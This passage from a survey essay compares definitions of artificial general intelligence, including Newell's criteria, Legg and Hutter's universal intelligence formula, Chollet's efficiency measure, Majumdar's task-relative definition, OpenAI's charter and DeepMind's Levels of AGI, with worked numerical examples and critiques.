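10. It acquires abilities by developing, as a child does.
11. It could have arisen through evolution.
12. A brain could implement it.

Newell considered the first criterion the most important, and he meant it almost literally. A mind, like a computer, can in principle carry out any procedure, though people forget steps and make mistakes.

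Anderson and Lebiere suggested a way to check each criterion. They proposed a reading comprehension test for language, but for evolution they could suggest little more than checking whether the theory addressed it.

They then graded two theories, classical connectionism and their own theory, ACT-R. Classical connectionism models the mind as a network of simple units and is an ancestor of today's language models. ACT-R combines explicit rules with quantities that determine which rule or memory comes to mind. They had planned to use letter grades, but felt uneasy about marking their own theory against a rival, so they ranked each theory's success on a criterion only against its success on the other eleven. ACT-R's best result was on speed, connectionism's was on fitting the brain, and both did worst on evolution. A theory's supporters can use such grades to decide what to work on next, but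 not to tell which theory is better or whether either is good enough.

Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, objected that the test rewards a theory for covering many areas but does not penalise it for false predictions. *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space* (2023) notes that nothing has to "truly matter" to the mind Newell describes, and that this mind needs no social abilities. The social omission is the more serious one for AGI, because a system that could not work out what a customer or colleague wanted would fail at a large share of ordinary jobs.

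The last three criteria made sense for Newell, who wanted to explain the human mind, but they don't belong in a definition of AGI. If a machine met the first nine, nobody would call it less intelligent because it hadn't developed through a childhood.

### Laird and Wray's requirements

Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, began with eight characteristics of an intelligent agent, its environment and its tasks. The environment is complex and changing, has patterns on several time scales, and contains other agents whose actions matter. Tasks can be complex, varied and new. The agent can interact with its surroundings only in limited ways, has limited computing power, and exists for a long time.

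From these they derived twelve requirements for an architecture. It should keep the same structure for every task and contain a symbol system. Seven more concern kinds of knowledge it should represent and use, including beliefs about things it can't currently perceive and knowledge of its own thinking. It should also be able to deliberate briefly or at length, learn in many ways, and learn continually as it works.

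The connection between the two lists is often easy to see. An agent with limited computing power in a changing world cannot think everything through, so it has to decide quickly when a car is coming and can take longer when choosing a house. (Pei Wang bases his definition of intelligence on limited knowledge and resources.) This connection is an advantage over Maruyama's list, because a critic can dispute a requirement by disputing the feature of the world that supports it. Laird and Wray believed their requirements were necessary for human-level intelligence but probably not sufficient.

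The most doubtful requirement is the symbol system. Newell's original criteria included the use of symbols and abstractions. Anderson and Lebiere rewrote this criterion as the ability to combine different kinds of knowledge, because they thought Newell had confused a mechanism with its function. Laird, who had built the Soar architecture with Newell, made a symbol system a requirement again. Language models now combine knowledge from law, chemistry and cooking, though nobody built a symbol system into them. They may have learned to implement one internally, but if that counts, the requirement excludes very little.

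### Fourteen areas of competence

Adams, Arel and colleagues met at a workshop in Tennessee in 2009 to plan a route to AGI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), they wanted a list that would help researchers design tests, and they adopted Laird and Wray's two lists with small changes. For example, they replaced the requirement for a fixed structure with a rule that new tasks must not require reprogramming, so a system could change its own structure but a programmer could not change it for the system.

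They then added fourteen areas in which people are competent: perception, physical action, memory, reasoning, attention, communication, planning, learning, motivation, emotion, social interaction, modelling oneself and others, building and creating, and handling quantities. Each area has several parts. For instance, motivation includes deferring gratification, and social interaction includes knowing what behaviour is appropriate.

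Adams and colleagues drew on developmental psychology but described their list as intuitive, and thought a precise one was beyond the science of the time. They were not committed to the specific items. They wanted a list because researchers who have built a test environment tend to set only the tasks that suit it. A team with a simulated kitchen, for example, would test cooking and not notice that its system can't comfort a child. With a broad list, the team can see what it has left out.

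One of the tests they proposed requires a system to learn video games that its developers have never seen, using only the picture, sound and controller. They also suggested testing systems in a preschool for robots, and with the reading curriculum and exams of an ordinary primary school.

They deliberately did not specify the order in which a machine should acquire the competences, because some researchers began with perception and others with language. This was wise, since machines have not acquired them in the order humans do.

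The list would be far too strict as a set of necessary conditions. It includes vision and smell, but people who are blind or have no sense of smell still have general intelligence.

### Shorter lists

*A Definition and a Test for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Park, 2020) proposes only one attribute, learning from other people's experience through language. For example, someone who has never seen cola but hears that it is a dark, fizzy drink that tastes good will drink it when offered some. A dolphin that hears of a shark behind the reef changes course, but it has not learned a new way to behave, because it already avoided sharks. Under Park's definition, an AI is at the human level if every possible experience has a description that would change the AI's behaviour exactly as the experience would.

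People don't meet this definition, because no description of cycling changes what a person can do the way a week of practice does. Park also proposes a much easier test: learning part of a language from scratch. He reasons that a learner who can pick up one new word can go on to learn the rest. However, many dogs learn what "walk" and "vet" mean but learn little more of the language.

Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, use philosophical argument to arrive at three conditions. The first is generativity, the ability to form new categories that make better sense of experience, as a young child does when she realizes that pouring water into a taller glass doesn't make more of it. The second is coordination, which means reconciling conflicting ideas and giving reasons. For example, a pupil shows coordination by naming the theorem that makes an answer correct instead of just saying "because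 it is A". The third is sustaining, which means keeping an identity over time and being able to explain one's changes of mind.

One could test coordination and sustaining by asking a system to defend its answers and then returning to them a week later. Generativity is harder to test because it is unclear how new a category has to be. Wang and Ji's examples range from the child with the glass to Einstein's theory of gravity, and a threshold near Einstein's theory would exclude nearly everyone.

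They also hold that these three attributes produce breadth, so a system that does many tasks without them only simulates intelligence. But a program could have all three and still be narrow, if it invented concepts, defended them and remembered its reasons only within algebra. The claim that it would then broaden resembles the early hope about chess, and needs its own evidence.

### How the lists compare

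The table compares four of these lists with Maruyama's. A dash means that a list has no clear counterpart to the attribute in that row. The last four rows show attributes that are not among his eight.

| Attribute | Newell | Laird and Wray | Adams and colleagues | Wang and Ji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Combining knowledge, including by inference | Symbols and deliberation | Reasoning | Giving reasons |
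| Autonomy | – | – | Partly: creating subgoals | – |
| Resilience | Coping with errors and surprises | – | – | Partly: keeping an identity |
| Integrity | Combining knowledge | One structure for all tasks | Partly: combining the senses | Partly: reconciling ideas |
| Morality | – | – | Partly: altruism and sympathy | – |
| Emotion | – | – | Emotion | – |
| Embodiment | – | – | Physical skills | – |
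| Embeddedness | Coping with a changing world | Assumed about the agent's world | Assumed in the tests | – |
| Memory | Vast knowledge | Many kinds of knowledge | Five kinds of memory | Partly: accounting for past views |
| Social understanding | – | Partly: other agents matter | Social interaction, modelling others | – |
| Language | Language | – | Communication | – |
| Learning quickly | Partly: learning at human speed | – | – | – |

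Every list includes reasoning, learning and some form of integration, though Maruyama counts learning as part of logic. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the lists are related. Laird worked with Newell, while Adams and colleagues started from Laird and Wray. Scheibl, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a cognitive architecture to enable natural language interaction*, also drew partly on Laird's work for their list for robots: perception, attention, reasoning, reasoning about one's own knowledge, choosing actions, memory and learning.

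Only Maruyama's list includes choosing one's own final goals, healing and reproducing, and judging right from wrong. He defended all of these attributes by appealing to survival. None of the other lists starts from survival, so he probably included them because of that argument rather than because general intelligence obviously requires them.

The lists include many ways of learning, but almost none include learning from few examples or specify how much experience learning should take. *Evaluation of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, by Bieger, Thórisson and colleagues, does emphasise this. It proposes measuring how fast a system learns, how much it retains, how well it transfers old knowledge to new tasks, and whether new learning interferes with old. Two systems with equal scores today could differ greatly on these measures, and the faster learner would cope better with a job that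 nobody had prepared it for.

### Why the lists differ

The lists partly describe different kinds of things. Using language is a behaviour, a symbol system is a mechanism, and a changing world is a feature of the environment. Someone could accept one item of each kind without contradiction, since a mechanism might produce the behaviour that the environment requires.

In *What we might look for in an AGI benchmark*, Rohrer argues for judging machines only by how well they perform tasks. If a machine matched people across a broad range of tasks, he writes, it would arguably not matter whether it worked in a biologically plausible way. In *If Intelligence Isn't Binary, What Is It?*, however, luccogzest concludes that intelligence is fundamentally a property of how a system processes information. Rohrer's approach is better for deciding what counts as an AGI, because people recognised one another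 as intelligent long before they knew anything about neurons. But knowing how a system processes information is more useful for predicting where it will fail before anyone has tried it.

The lists also have different purposes. Scheibl and colleagues wanted robots that people could teach by talking to them, so their robot has to know what it doesn't know in order to ask. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016) describes a list by the cognitive scientist Ron Sun that requires realism about evolution and everyday life. That requirement makes sense for a model of people, but not for a machine that only has to do their work. More recent lists, such as the ten domains of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and Google DeepMind's cognitive framework, are for comparing AI with people.

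Bieger and colleagues conclude that there can be no consensus on the features general AI systems should have, because these systems have countless uses. That is a good reason not to expect one test to suit everybody, but a weaker reason to give up on a definition, which only has to cover what the word "general" adds to "artificial intelligence".

### Should memory be on the list?

An attribute belongs in a definition of AGI if a system without it could meet all the other conditions and still not be generally intelligent. Memory is a good example, since it is on most of the other lists but not Maruyama's.

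The item "memory" first needs a definite meaning. Working memory, which holds what one is thinking about now, is easy to defend, because a reader who forgot the start of every sentence before reaching the end would understand very little. The case for lasting memory of new events is less clear. After a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain in 1953 to treat his epilepsy, Molaison could hardly form such memories, but he still scored above average on intelligence tests and enjoyed crosswords. He could not have explained why he had changed his mind since last week, as Wang and Ji's third condition requires, yet it would be absurd to say that his intelligence was only simulated.

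Molaison could not have managed a building project, though, because each morning he would have forgotten what the builders had agreed the day before. Whether an AGI needs lasting memory therefore depends on whether its tasks include long ones. As with robustness, a definition that already requires the system to do most human jobs doesn't need to list memory separately. Notes like those a coding agent keeps might be enough memory.

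Maruyama's list does not specify any jobs. A machine could reason, pursue its own goals, repair itself and move around in a robot body, yet every night forget all it had learned. Memory would therefore be worth adding to his list, provided the item says what the system must be able to remember, not how it must store it. Memory also belongs on a test designer's checklist, even if the designer's definition already implies it, because a test made up only of one-hour tasks would not reveal that a system forgets everything overnight.

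## Can general intelligence be defined by a formula?

Unlike a list of attributes, a formula gives a way to compare a system that is excellent on five of eight attributes with one that is fair on all eight, because it turns performance into a single number. But most of the dispute over the formulas is about which tasks should count and by how much, which somebody still has to decide.

### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

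In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one, "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically.

On each turn, an environment sends an agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The reward represents a goal, so a test can work on an agent that understands no language, much as a trainer uses treats to teach a dog a trick. Almost any game, puzzle or job can take this form.

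The formula must also weigh early rewards against later ones. An agent that earns 0.9 every turn has 90 after 100 turns, while one that spends 80 turns exploring at 0.2 and then earns 1 per turn has 36. After 1,000 turns, the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a time scale by admitting only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so each environment determines how much early rewards count relative to later ones.

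There are infinitely many environments, so a plain average won't work. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated rule also fits these numbers and gives 58 as the next one.

They measure simplicity by K, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

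Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in environment μ, and the sum runs over every environment that fits the rules and that a computer could simulate.

Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Agent A earns the full reward in the simplest environment and nothing in the others, so it scores 0.5. Agent B earns 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6, so it scores 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.075 = 0.475, slightly less than Agent A, even though it performs moderately well in all three environments.

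But the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. In a different language, the same three environments might have K equal to 3, 2 and 1. B would now win easily, even though neither agent has changed.

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Score in first language | Score in second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in first language | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | | |
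| Weight in second language | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 | | |
| Agent A's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.475 | 0.5125 |

With the full set of environments, the formula ranks some simple cases sensibly. Deep Blue earns a high reward at chess, but chess is one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many, and Deep Blue does badly in the rest. A crude program that remembers which action was rewarded after each observation scores higher. However, the formula also gives almost no weight to any single realistic job. If the shortest description of a hospital took 1,000 bits, which is surely too few, running it well would add at most 2^(−1000) to an agent's score, or about one part in 10^301.

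The formula also doesn't specify what score would count as AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how well a person would score, and suspected that a person might not score very high compared with some learning programs. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report that both men worked on, describes "Universal AI" as the theoretical endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence. It defines the earlier points by comparison with people, placing AGI at the human level and superintelligence above the level of large organizations of humans.

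### Does the choice of language matter?

Switching languages changes K by a limited amount, because a program written in one language will run in another with a translator added, so K grows by at most the translator's length. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a few bits matter a great deal. In the example, K changed by no more than two bits for any environment.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of language can affect an agent's score. They describe an environment in which one of two possible first actions brings full reward for ever and the other brings none. If a language gives this environment 99.9% of the weight, every agent that starts with the rewarded action scores above 0.999 and every agent that starts with the other scores below 0.001, whatever they do next.

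They also proved results about AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, weights each by its simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It gets the highest possible score if it and the formula use the same language, but it can get almost the lowest if they use different ones. For some languages, an agent that always does nothing gets almost the highest possible score.

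Leike and Hutter proved that no agent earns at least as much as another in every environment and more in at least one. An agent that did would rank higher in any language. For any agent, one can construct an environment that rewards exactly what that agent does and punishes every deviation. If two agents differ at all in what they earn, each therefore ranks higher in some language, so the reversal in the worked example did not depend on the particular numbers chosen.

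The best defence of the formula is that these languages are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that rankings can change with the language, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and reasonably simple languages. Leike and Hutter agree that their own examples are unnatural, but nobody has satisfactorily defined what makes a language natural. Requiring short translators to and from a standard language would still leave someone to choose the standard. An evaluator could score two agents using several ordinary programming languages and trust the ranking if it were the same in all of them. This would provide useful evidence about those two agents, but not an absolute scale.

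*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) raises a different objection. It accepts linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but objects to using Occam's razor to weight them. Someone making a prediction should often prefer simple hypotheses, but it is much less clear that someone evaluating a machine's intelligence should give more weight to simple environments, particularly if the machine will work in complicated ones.

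### From the formula to a test

No program can calculate K for every environment. To prove that a program is the shortest, one would have to rule out every shorter one, and no general method can determine which of those will eventually stop with the right output and which will run forever. The length of any known description is therefore an upper limit on K, but one usually can't tell whether K is lower.

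Legg and Hutter did not think this counted against a definition. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, though they can check for only a limited number of patterns. If they had defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could deliberately construct a patterned sequence that passed them all.

Using the formula to measure intelligence requires a practical test. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by sampling short programs as environments, and tried the method on several artificial agents. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed a fuller test in 2010. It replaces Kolmogorov complexity (K) with a measure that accounts for a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the measure computable. The exercises start easy and become harder as the subject succeeds, so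 an examiner can stop at any time and still have an estimate. The environments are also balanced so that random behaviour scores zero on average. In principle, the same test could be given to a child, a chimpanzee or a computer.

A small trial in 2011 compared people with Q-learning, a simple method for learning from rewards, on short abstract exercises. Q-learning did about as well as the people. Nobody thought the program was as intelligent as a person, so the result is a good reason to doubt that such exercises capture what makes people generally intelligent.

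### Chollet: intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued that performance scores measure the wrong thing because they capture skill rather than the process that produces it. A developer can make a program skilled at almost any known task by building in the answers or supplying unlimited practice. If a chess program needs a hundred million games to play as well as a child does after a thousand, it has the same skill as the child but is a much worse learner.

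He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. In outline, the formula is

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × difficulty / (priors + experience)]

where the last fraction is averaged over the courses of training that bring the system up to the required skill. Each quantity in the fraction compares information with the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough, which we can call the solution:

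- Priors are the share of the solution that the system's starting state already supplies.
- Experience is the relevant and new information that the system receives in training, again as a share of the solution. Repeating something the system already knows adds nothing.
- Difficulty, or "generalization difficulty", is the share of the solution still missing once one has the starting state and the shortest program that handles every training case perfectly.

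Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.2 and the other 0.5. Difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience is 0.6/0.3 = 2 for the faster learner and 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the slower one, so the task contributes twice as much to the faster learner's intelligence as to the slower one's.

In his difficulty term, Chollet departs from the usual appeal to Occam's razor. He imagines a program that has to label points on a line. It learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but this rule fails on the next point, −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly. A new situation may require the information that the simplest rule discards.

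Chollet also rejects the idea of a universal scale. No method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem, so a learner can be good only over a limited range of problems. He compares the mind to the body. Some people are fitter than others across most sports, but even a very fit person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human minds are similarly specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one. He would therefore measure AI over the range of tasks that humans can learn, and his formula includes an explicitly subjective value for each task.

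Chollet's formula makes this choice explicit instead of hiding it inside a programming language, but it also uses shortest programs, so it is no easier to compute exactly. He offers it as a useful guide for research, not as the one true definition. He based the ARC-AGI benchmarks of visual puzzles on the same idea. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that these benchmarks may measure aptitude at one class of puzzle.

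If AGI is defined by learning efficiency, a machine that could do every human job from the start would hardly count as intelligent, because it would have very little left to learn and its difficulty scores would be close to zero. Chollet would say that the intelligence lay in whatever process produced the machine. That may be right as an account of the word "intelligence", but an employer or a government would care much more about what the machine could do. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion in dialogue form, takes the sensible middle position that efficient learning is one sign of intelligence but probably not the whole of it.

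The formula is also hard to apply to language models, because the definition of intelligence doesn't specify whether the system being tested is the finished model or the untrained network and its learning method. In the first case, everything the model absorbed from its training text counts as priors, while in the second, the relevant part of that text counts as experience. The denominator is large compared with a newborn child's in both cases, but the mix of quantities in the formula is different.

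Efficiency can also mean using little computing power or energy, which Chollet discusses but leaves out of the formula. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on his puzzles, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in cost-efficiency.

### Wang: making do with too little

Pei Wang, who has worked on general-purpose AI since the 1990s, includes limited resources in his definition of intelligence. In 1995 he defined it as the ability of an information-processing agent to "adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources". Such an agent has a finite memory and processor, has to answer in time to be useful, and may at any moment face a question it has no ready method for. Similarly, a doctor in an emergency department can't wait for every test result and has to use what she learns from one patient to help treat the next.

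His program NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, applies this definition. It treats no belief as certain and gives each one two numbers. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable, and confidence rises with the amount of evidence. With the usual settings, the confidence after n observations is n/(n + 1). After one white swan, "swans are white" has a frequency of 1 but a confidence of only 0.5. After nine white swans and a black one, the frequency is 0.9 and the confidence is about 0.91. NARS can thus give an answer at any time and revise it later.

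Legg and Hutter argue that a definition of intelligence should not mention limits on resources. If every real system has limits, mentioning them is superfluous. If someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had resources to spare. A rat that could learn and solve problems like a person would, Legg and Hutter say, be as intelligent as a person, not more intelligent because its brain was smaller.

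The disagreement is clearest over AIXI. It has the highest score on Legg and Hutter's scale, but it is not intelligent at all by Wang's definition, because it needs unlimited computation and never has to work with limited resources. Wang's definition has an advantage with the enormous table of questions and answers, a thought experiment that goes back to the philosopher Ned Block. His definition excludes the table because it has all the knowledge it could need and adapts to nothing. Wang's definition fits ordinary usage less well for the powerful computer.

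The dispute matters less for AGI than it seems, since anything people build will have limits. Wang's definition has a bigger gap, which is that it sets no level of ability. Rats and some quite simple programs adapt with too little knowledge and too few resources. The definition helps designers distinguish one kind of system from another, but it does not determine when a machine has become as general as a person.

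### Bennett's artificial scientist

Bennett (2025), in *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's idea of adaptation and counts a machine as an AGI if it can adapt to as wide a range of problems as a working scientist can. It would have to decide which questions matter, plan and run useful experiments, work out causes, and balance gathering knowledge against using it.

Bennett objects that Legg and Hutter, and also Chollet, treat intelligence as a property of software. Software does nothing until hardware runs it, and the result succeeds or fails only in some environment, which includes the people who judge it. Bennett writes success as f3(f2(f1)), where f1 is the software, f2 the hardware and f3 the environment. Changing f2 or f3 can turn success into failure even if f1 stays the same, so he thinks it is pointless to make claims about the outcome from f1 alone.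 He calls this mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind and body, and considers the dependence on language that Leike and Hutter found an example of it.

Bennett avoids choosing weights by comparing whole systems. One system is more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more besides. This leaves most comparisons undecided. For example, a machine might design better experiments than any chemist but be unable to carry a tray of flasks, in which case neither the machine nor the chemist is more adaptable. Bennett also counts the energy and the amount of data a system needs, so a machine that matched every scientist but used as much power as a small town might not qualify as an AGI, though few people would reject it for that reason.

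Bennett replaces simplicity with "weakness". By this he means that a learner should choose the hypothesis that rules out the least while still fitting what it has seen. He reports that in experiments on binary arithmetic, this improved generalisation by 110–500% over choosing the simplest hypothesis.

*Why Is Anything Conscious?* (2024) gives the mathematical case. In a simple example, the wider task may require any combination of ten outputs that the learner has not yet needed, and every combination is equally likely. A policy, or rule for behaving, keeps working if it allows all the outputs that turn out to be required. A policy that allows eight of the ten fails if either of the other two is required, so its chance of working is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. A policy that allows only five has a 1/32 chance.

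The calculation is correct, but it assumes that every combination is equally likely, which is as much an assumption about the world as a preference for simple environments is. Real tasks are related, so a cook who learns that a new dish needs an oven can guess that it also needs a baking tin. Where such patterns exist, a policy that uses them may do better than the weakest one that fits. Bennett's experiments are some evidence that weakness is useful, but they tested only binary arithmetic, so they give limited support to a claim about adapting in general.

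The human scientist is also an unusual standard, because most people never do research but are still generally intelligent. If Bennett means only the everyday ability to test a guess and learn from the result, the standard is reasonable but not especially scientific. If he means the abilities of a working physicist, meeting the standard would be good evidence of AGI, but failing to meet it would not show that a machine lacked general intelligence.

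### "The Relativity of AGI"

If every formula depends on a choice of tasks, a definition can include that choice. *The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) does this with the expression AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B). It means that agent A is an AGI relative to a family of tasks T, a distribution μ that gives the probability of meeting each task, a measure of performance Π, and a budget B of computing power, time, memory, data and tools.

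The agent must satisfy nine axioms. The central one, breadth, requires it to reach a threshold θ on a randomly drawn task with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the tolerated rate of failure. It also has to:

- learn a task after limited practice, and do better on new tasks because of earlier ones
- manage combinations of tasks it can do separately
- cope with small changes to a task
- carry out high-level goals without special programming for each
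- benefit from tools
- know how likely it is to succeed
- obey constraints such as safety rules

Some of these axioms would exclude systems that most people would call AGI. The axiom on tools requires the agent to improve measurably when it gets them, so an agent that was already perfect without tools would fail. The axiom on learning from earlier tasks has the same flaw. Many people would fail the axiom on knowing how likely they are to succeed, because they are overconfident.

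#### Generality depends on the tasks

Majumdar's main result is that the same agent can be an AGI relative to one distribution of tasks and not another. The proof takes a task the agent does well and one it does badly, and considers two distributions, each made up entirely of one of these tasks. The result is clearly correct. For example, a translator who handles 97% of the documents in a law firm may manage only half of those in a hospital. The result is useful mostly because it means people who claim to have built AGI have to say which tasks they mean.

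Majumdar goes further and says that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can destroy the property. His theorem doesn't show this, because it requires a change larger than δ. Suppose an agent is allowed to fail 5% of its tasks and currently fails none. If 1% of its tasks are replaced with ones it can't do, it still succeeds on 99% and passes. A tiny change could disqualify only an agent that was already close to the limit.

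A theorem on robustness has a similar error. Majumdar concludes that an agent fails the axiom if some permitted change makes it do noticeably worse on any positive share of tasks, however small. This follows only if the tolerance is zero. With a tolerance of 5%, an agent can do noticeably worse on 1% of tasks and still satisfy the axiom.

Another theorem concerns an agent that learns from n tasks drawn at random, where I measures how much information about those particular tasks it has retained. The expected gap between its average performance on them and on new tasks from the same distribution is at most √(2I/n). With I equal to 2 and 400 tasks, the limit is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the gap is limited, results on the tasks tested are a fair guide to performance on the rest. This makes the theorem more encouraging for an evaluator than Majumdar suggests when he presents it as a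 limit on what evidence of transfer can establish.

#### Can anyone certify an AGI?

Majumdar claims that no computable procedure can certify AGI, including one that an AI runs on itself. He relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about computer programs. The theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, provided the property concerns what programs do rather than how they are written. Rice proved that no single procedure can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it has such a property.

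The theorem probably does not apply here, because it concerns programs that may run forever, whereas Majumdar's agents have fixed budgets. If there were a finite number of tasks and a time limit on each, one could in principle calculate the answer by running the agent on all of them, though this might take an extremely long time.

Even where Rice's theorem applies, it rules out only a single procedure that works for all agents, and evaluators may still be able to establish the facts about a particular agent. Similarly, mathematicians prove particular theorems even though no procedure can decide every mathematical statement. Evaluators also don't need certainty. If an agent fails 20 out of 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the agreed distribution, its true failure rate is almost certainly below 5%. The difficult part is agreeing on a distribution and drawing fairly from it, which is a problem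 unrelated to Rice's theorem.

Majumdar concludes that plans for AI to improve itself repeatedly are "ill-posed" if they rely on the AI certifying its own generality. That may be right, but such plans don't have to rely on this. An AI could write a successor, test both on a thousand problems and keep the better one, as engineers do with ordinary software. It might make mistakes that build up over time, but it could continue without proving that it is general.

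He also calls forecasts of when AGI will arrive category errors. This criticism is fair if a forecast leaves AGI undefined, but it doesn't apply if the forecast specifies the tasks, the pass mark and the budget. An example would be a prediction that by 2030 an AI costing less than an accountant's salary will do 95% of the work in a typical accountant's year to a client's satisfaction.

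## Can it be defined by comparison with people?

Users of Majumdar's expression must choose the tasks and the pass mark themselves. A comparison with people supplies both, since the tasks are those that people do and the pass mark is how well people do them. Most AI companies define AGI this way, and since 2023 researchers have developed detailed versions with percentiles and scores. They compare machines with quite different people.

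### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company has also used other wordings. Brockman and Sutskever, in *The OpenAI Mission*, wrote "automated systems" instead, which might include a system that needs somebody to start it and check the result. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as systems that are "generally smarter than humans". This description does not mention work, so a system that only answered questions could qualify.

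The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or money. Suppose a clinic employs six clerks who each earn $30,000 a year and four surgeons who each earn $300,000. A system that outperforms the clerks but not the surgeons can do 60% of the jobs, but only 13% of the work measured by pay. Mann's Economic Turing Test weights jobs by money.

The word "outperform" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. A translation program may be worse than a professional translator, better than most people who speak both languages, and a thousand times cheaper than either. OpenAI's benchmark GDPval attempts to measure performance at work. According to the University of Sydney (2026), it uses tasks based on real work products, such as project documents and data analyses. But Adam Karvonen, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, thought Anthropic's model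 Opus was "completely awful" at the manufacturing tasks he gave it, though GDPval had put it near human parity in that field. One person's trial proves little, but producing documents is only part of most jobs. An engineer, for example, also has to find out what the client needs and notice when the drawings are out of date.

"Valuable" is the oddest of the three, because the value of work changes when machines can do it. If software learns to do all bookkeeping very cheaply, bookkeeping becomes a much smaller share of what people pay for, and the software then does less "economically valuable work" than it first seemed to. If this happened to one job after another, most of the remaining value might always lie in what machines could not do, and AGI would never arrive. Counting the work that people were paid for in a fixed year, such as 2018, solves this problem. But the definition still leaves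 out unpaid work, such as a man looking after his mother at home, even though it would include the same care from a nurse he hired.

Much paid work is also physical, and the charter doesn't exclude it. Taken literally, OpenAI's definition may therefore require good robots, unlike the definitions below.

### "Levels of AGI"

Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, analysed nine definitions, including OpenAI's. They objected that some abilities we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. A machine may also be able to do a valuable job without doing it, perhaps because the law forbids it. Morris and colleagues, who worked at Google DeepMind, drew six principles from their analysis:

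- Judge what a system can do, not the process by which it does it.
- Consider both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones. Metacognitive tasks concern one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.
- Count what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
- Test it on realistic tasks that people value, a property called ecological validity.
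- Define stages on the way to AGI and not only an endpoint.

The first principle removes any need for consciousness or a symbol system, and the third removes the need for a body.

They then set up a grid with two degrees of generality, narrow and general, on one side and levels of performance, most of which are defined by percentiles, on the other. A system at the 90th percentile does better than 90% of the comparison group.

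| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | DALL-E 2, which draws pictures |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold |

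Level 0, "No AI", covers software such as an ordinary calculator. A later version of the paper renames level 4 "Exceptional". In the general column, Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its 2023 rivals at level 1, "Emerging AGI", and left every higher level empty. A general system at level 5 would be a superintelligence.

"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are fluent and literate in English. But Morris and colleagues don't apply this consistently. They rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people could draw, even though most people don't have that skill. DALL-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers, so it would presumably have ranked lower in a comparison with working illustrators.

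Competent AGI is also a higher standard than it sounds, because a system that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would have a wider range of skills than any person has ever had. The median bookkeeper, translator and tax lawyer, for example, could not do one another's jobs.

Morris and colleagues decline to set a percentage for how many tasks count as "most". They expect it to be very high but below 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too. Yet they also write that to show a system is not an AGI at some level, one need only find tasks that people can typically do and it can't. People can typically recognise faces, but some can't and are still generally intelligent. The rule therefore needs a limit on how many such failures to allow, which is the percentage that Morris and colleagues leave open.

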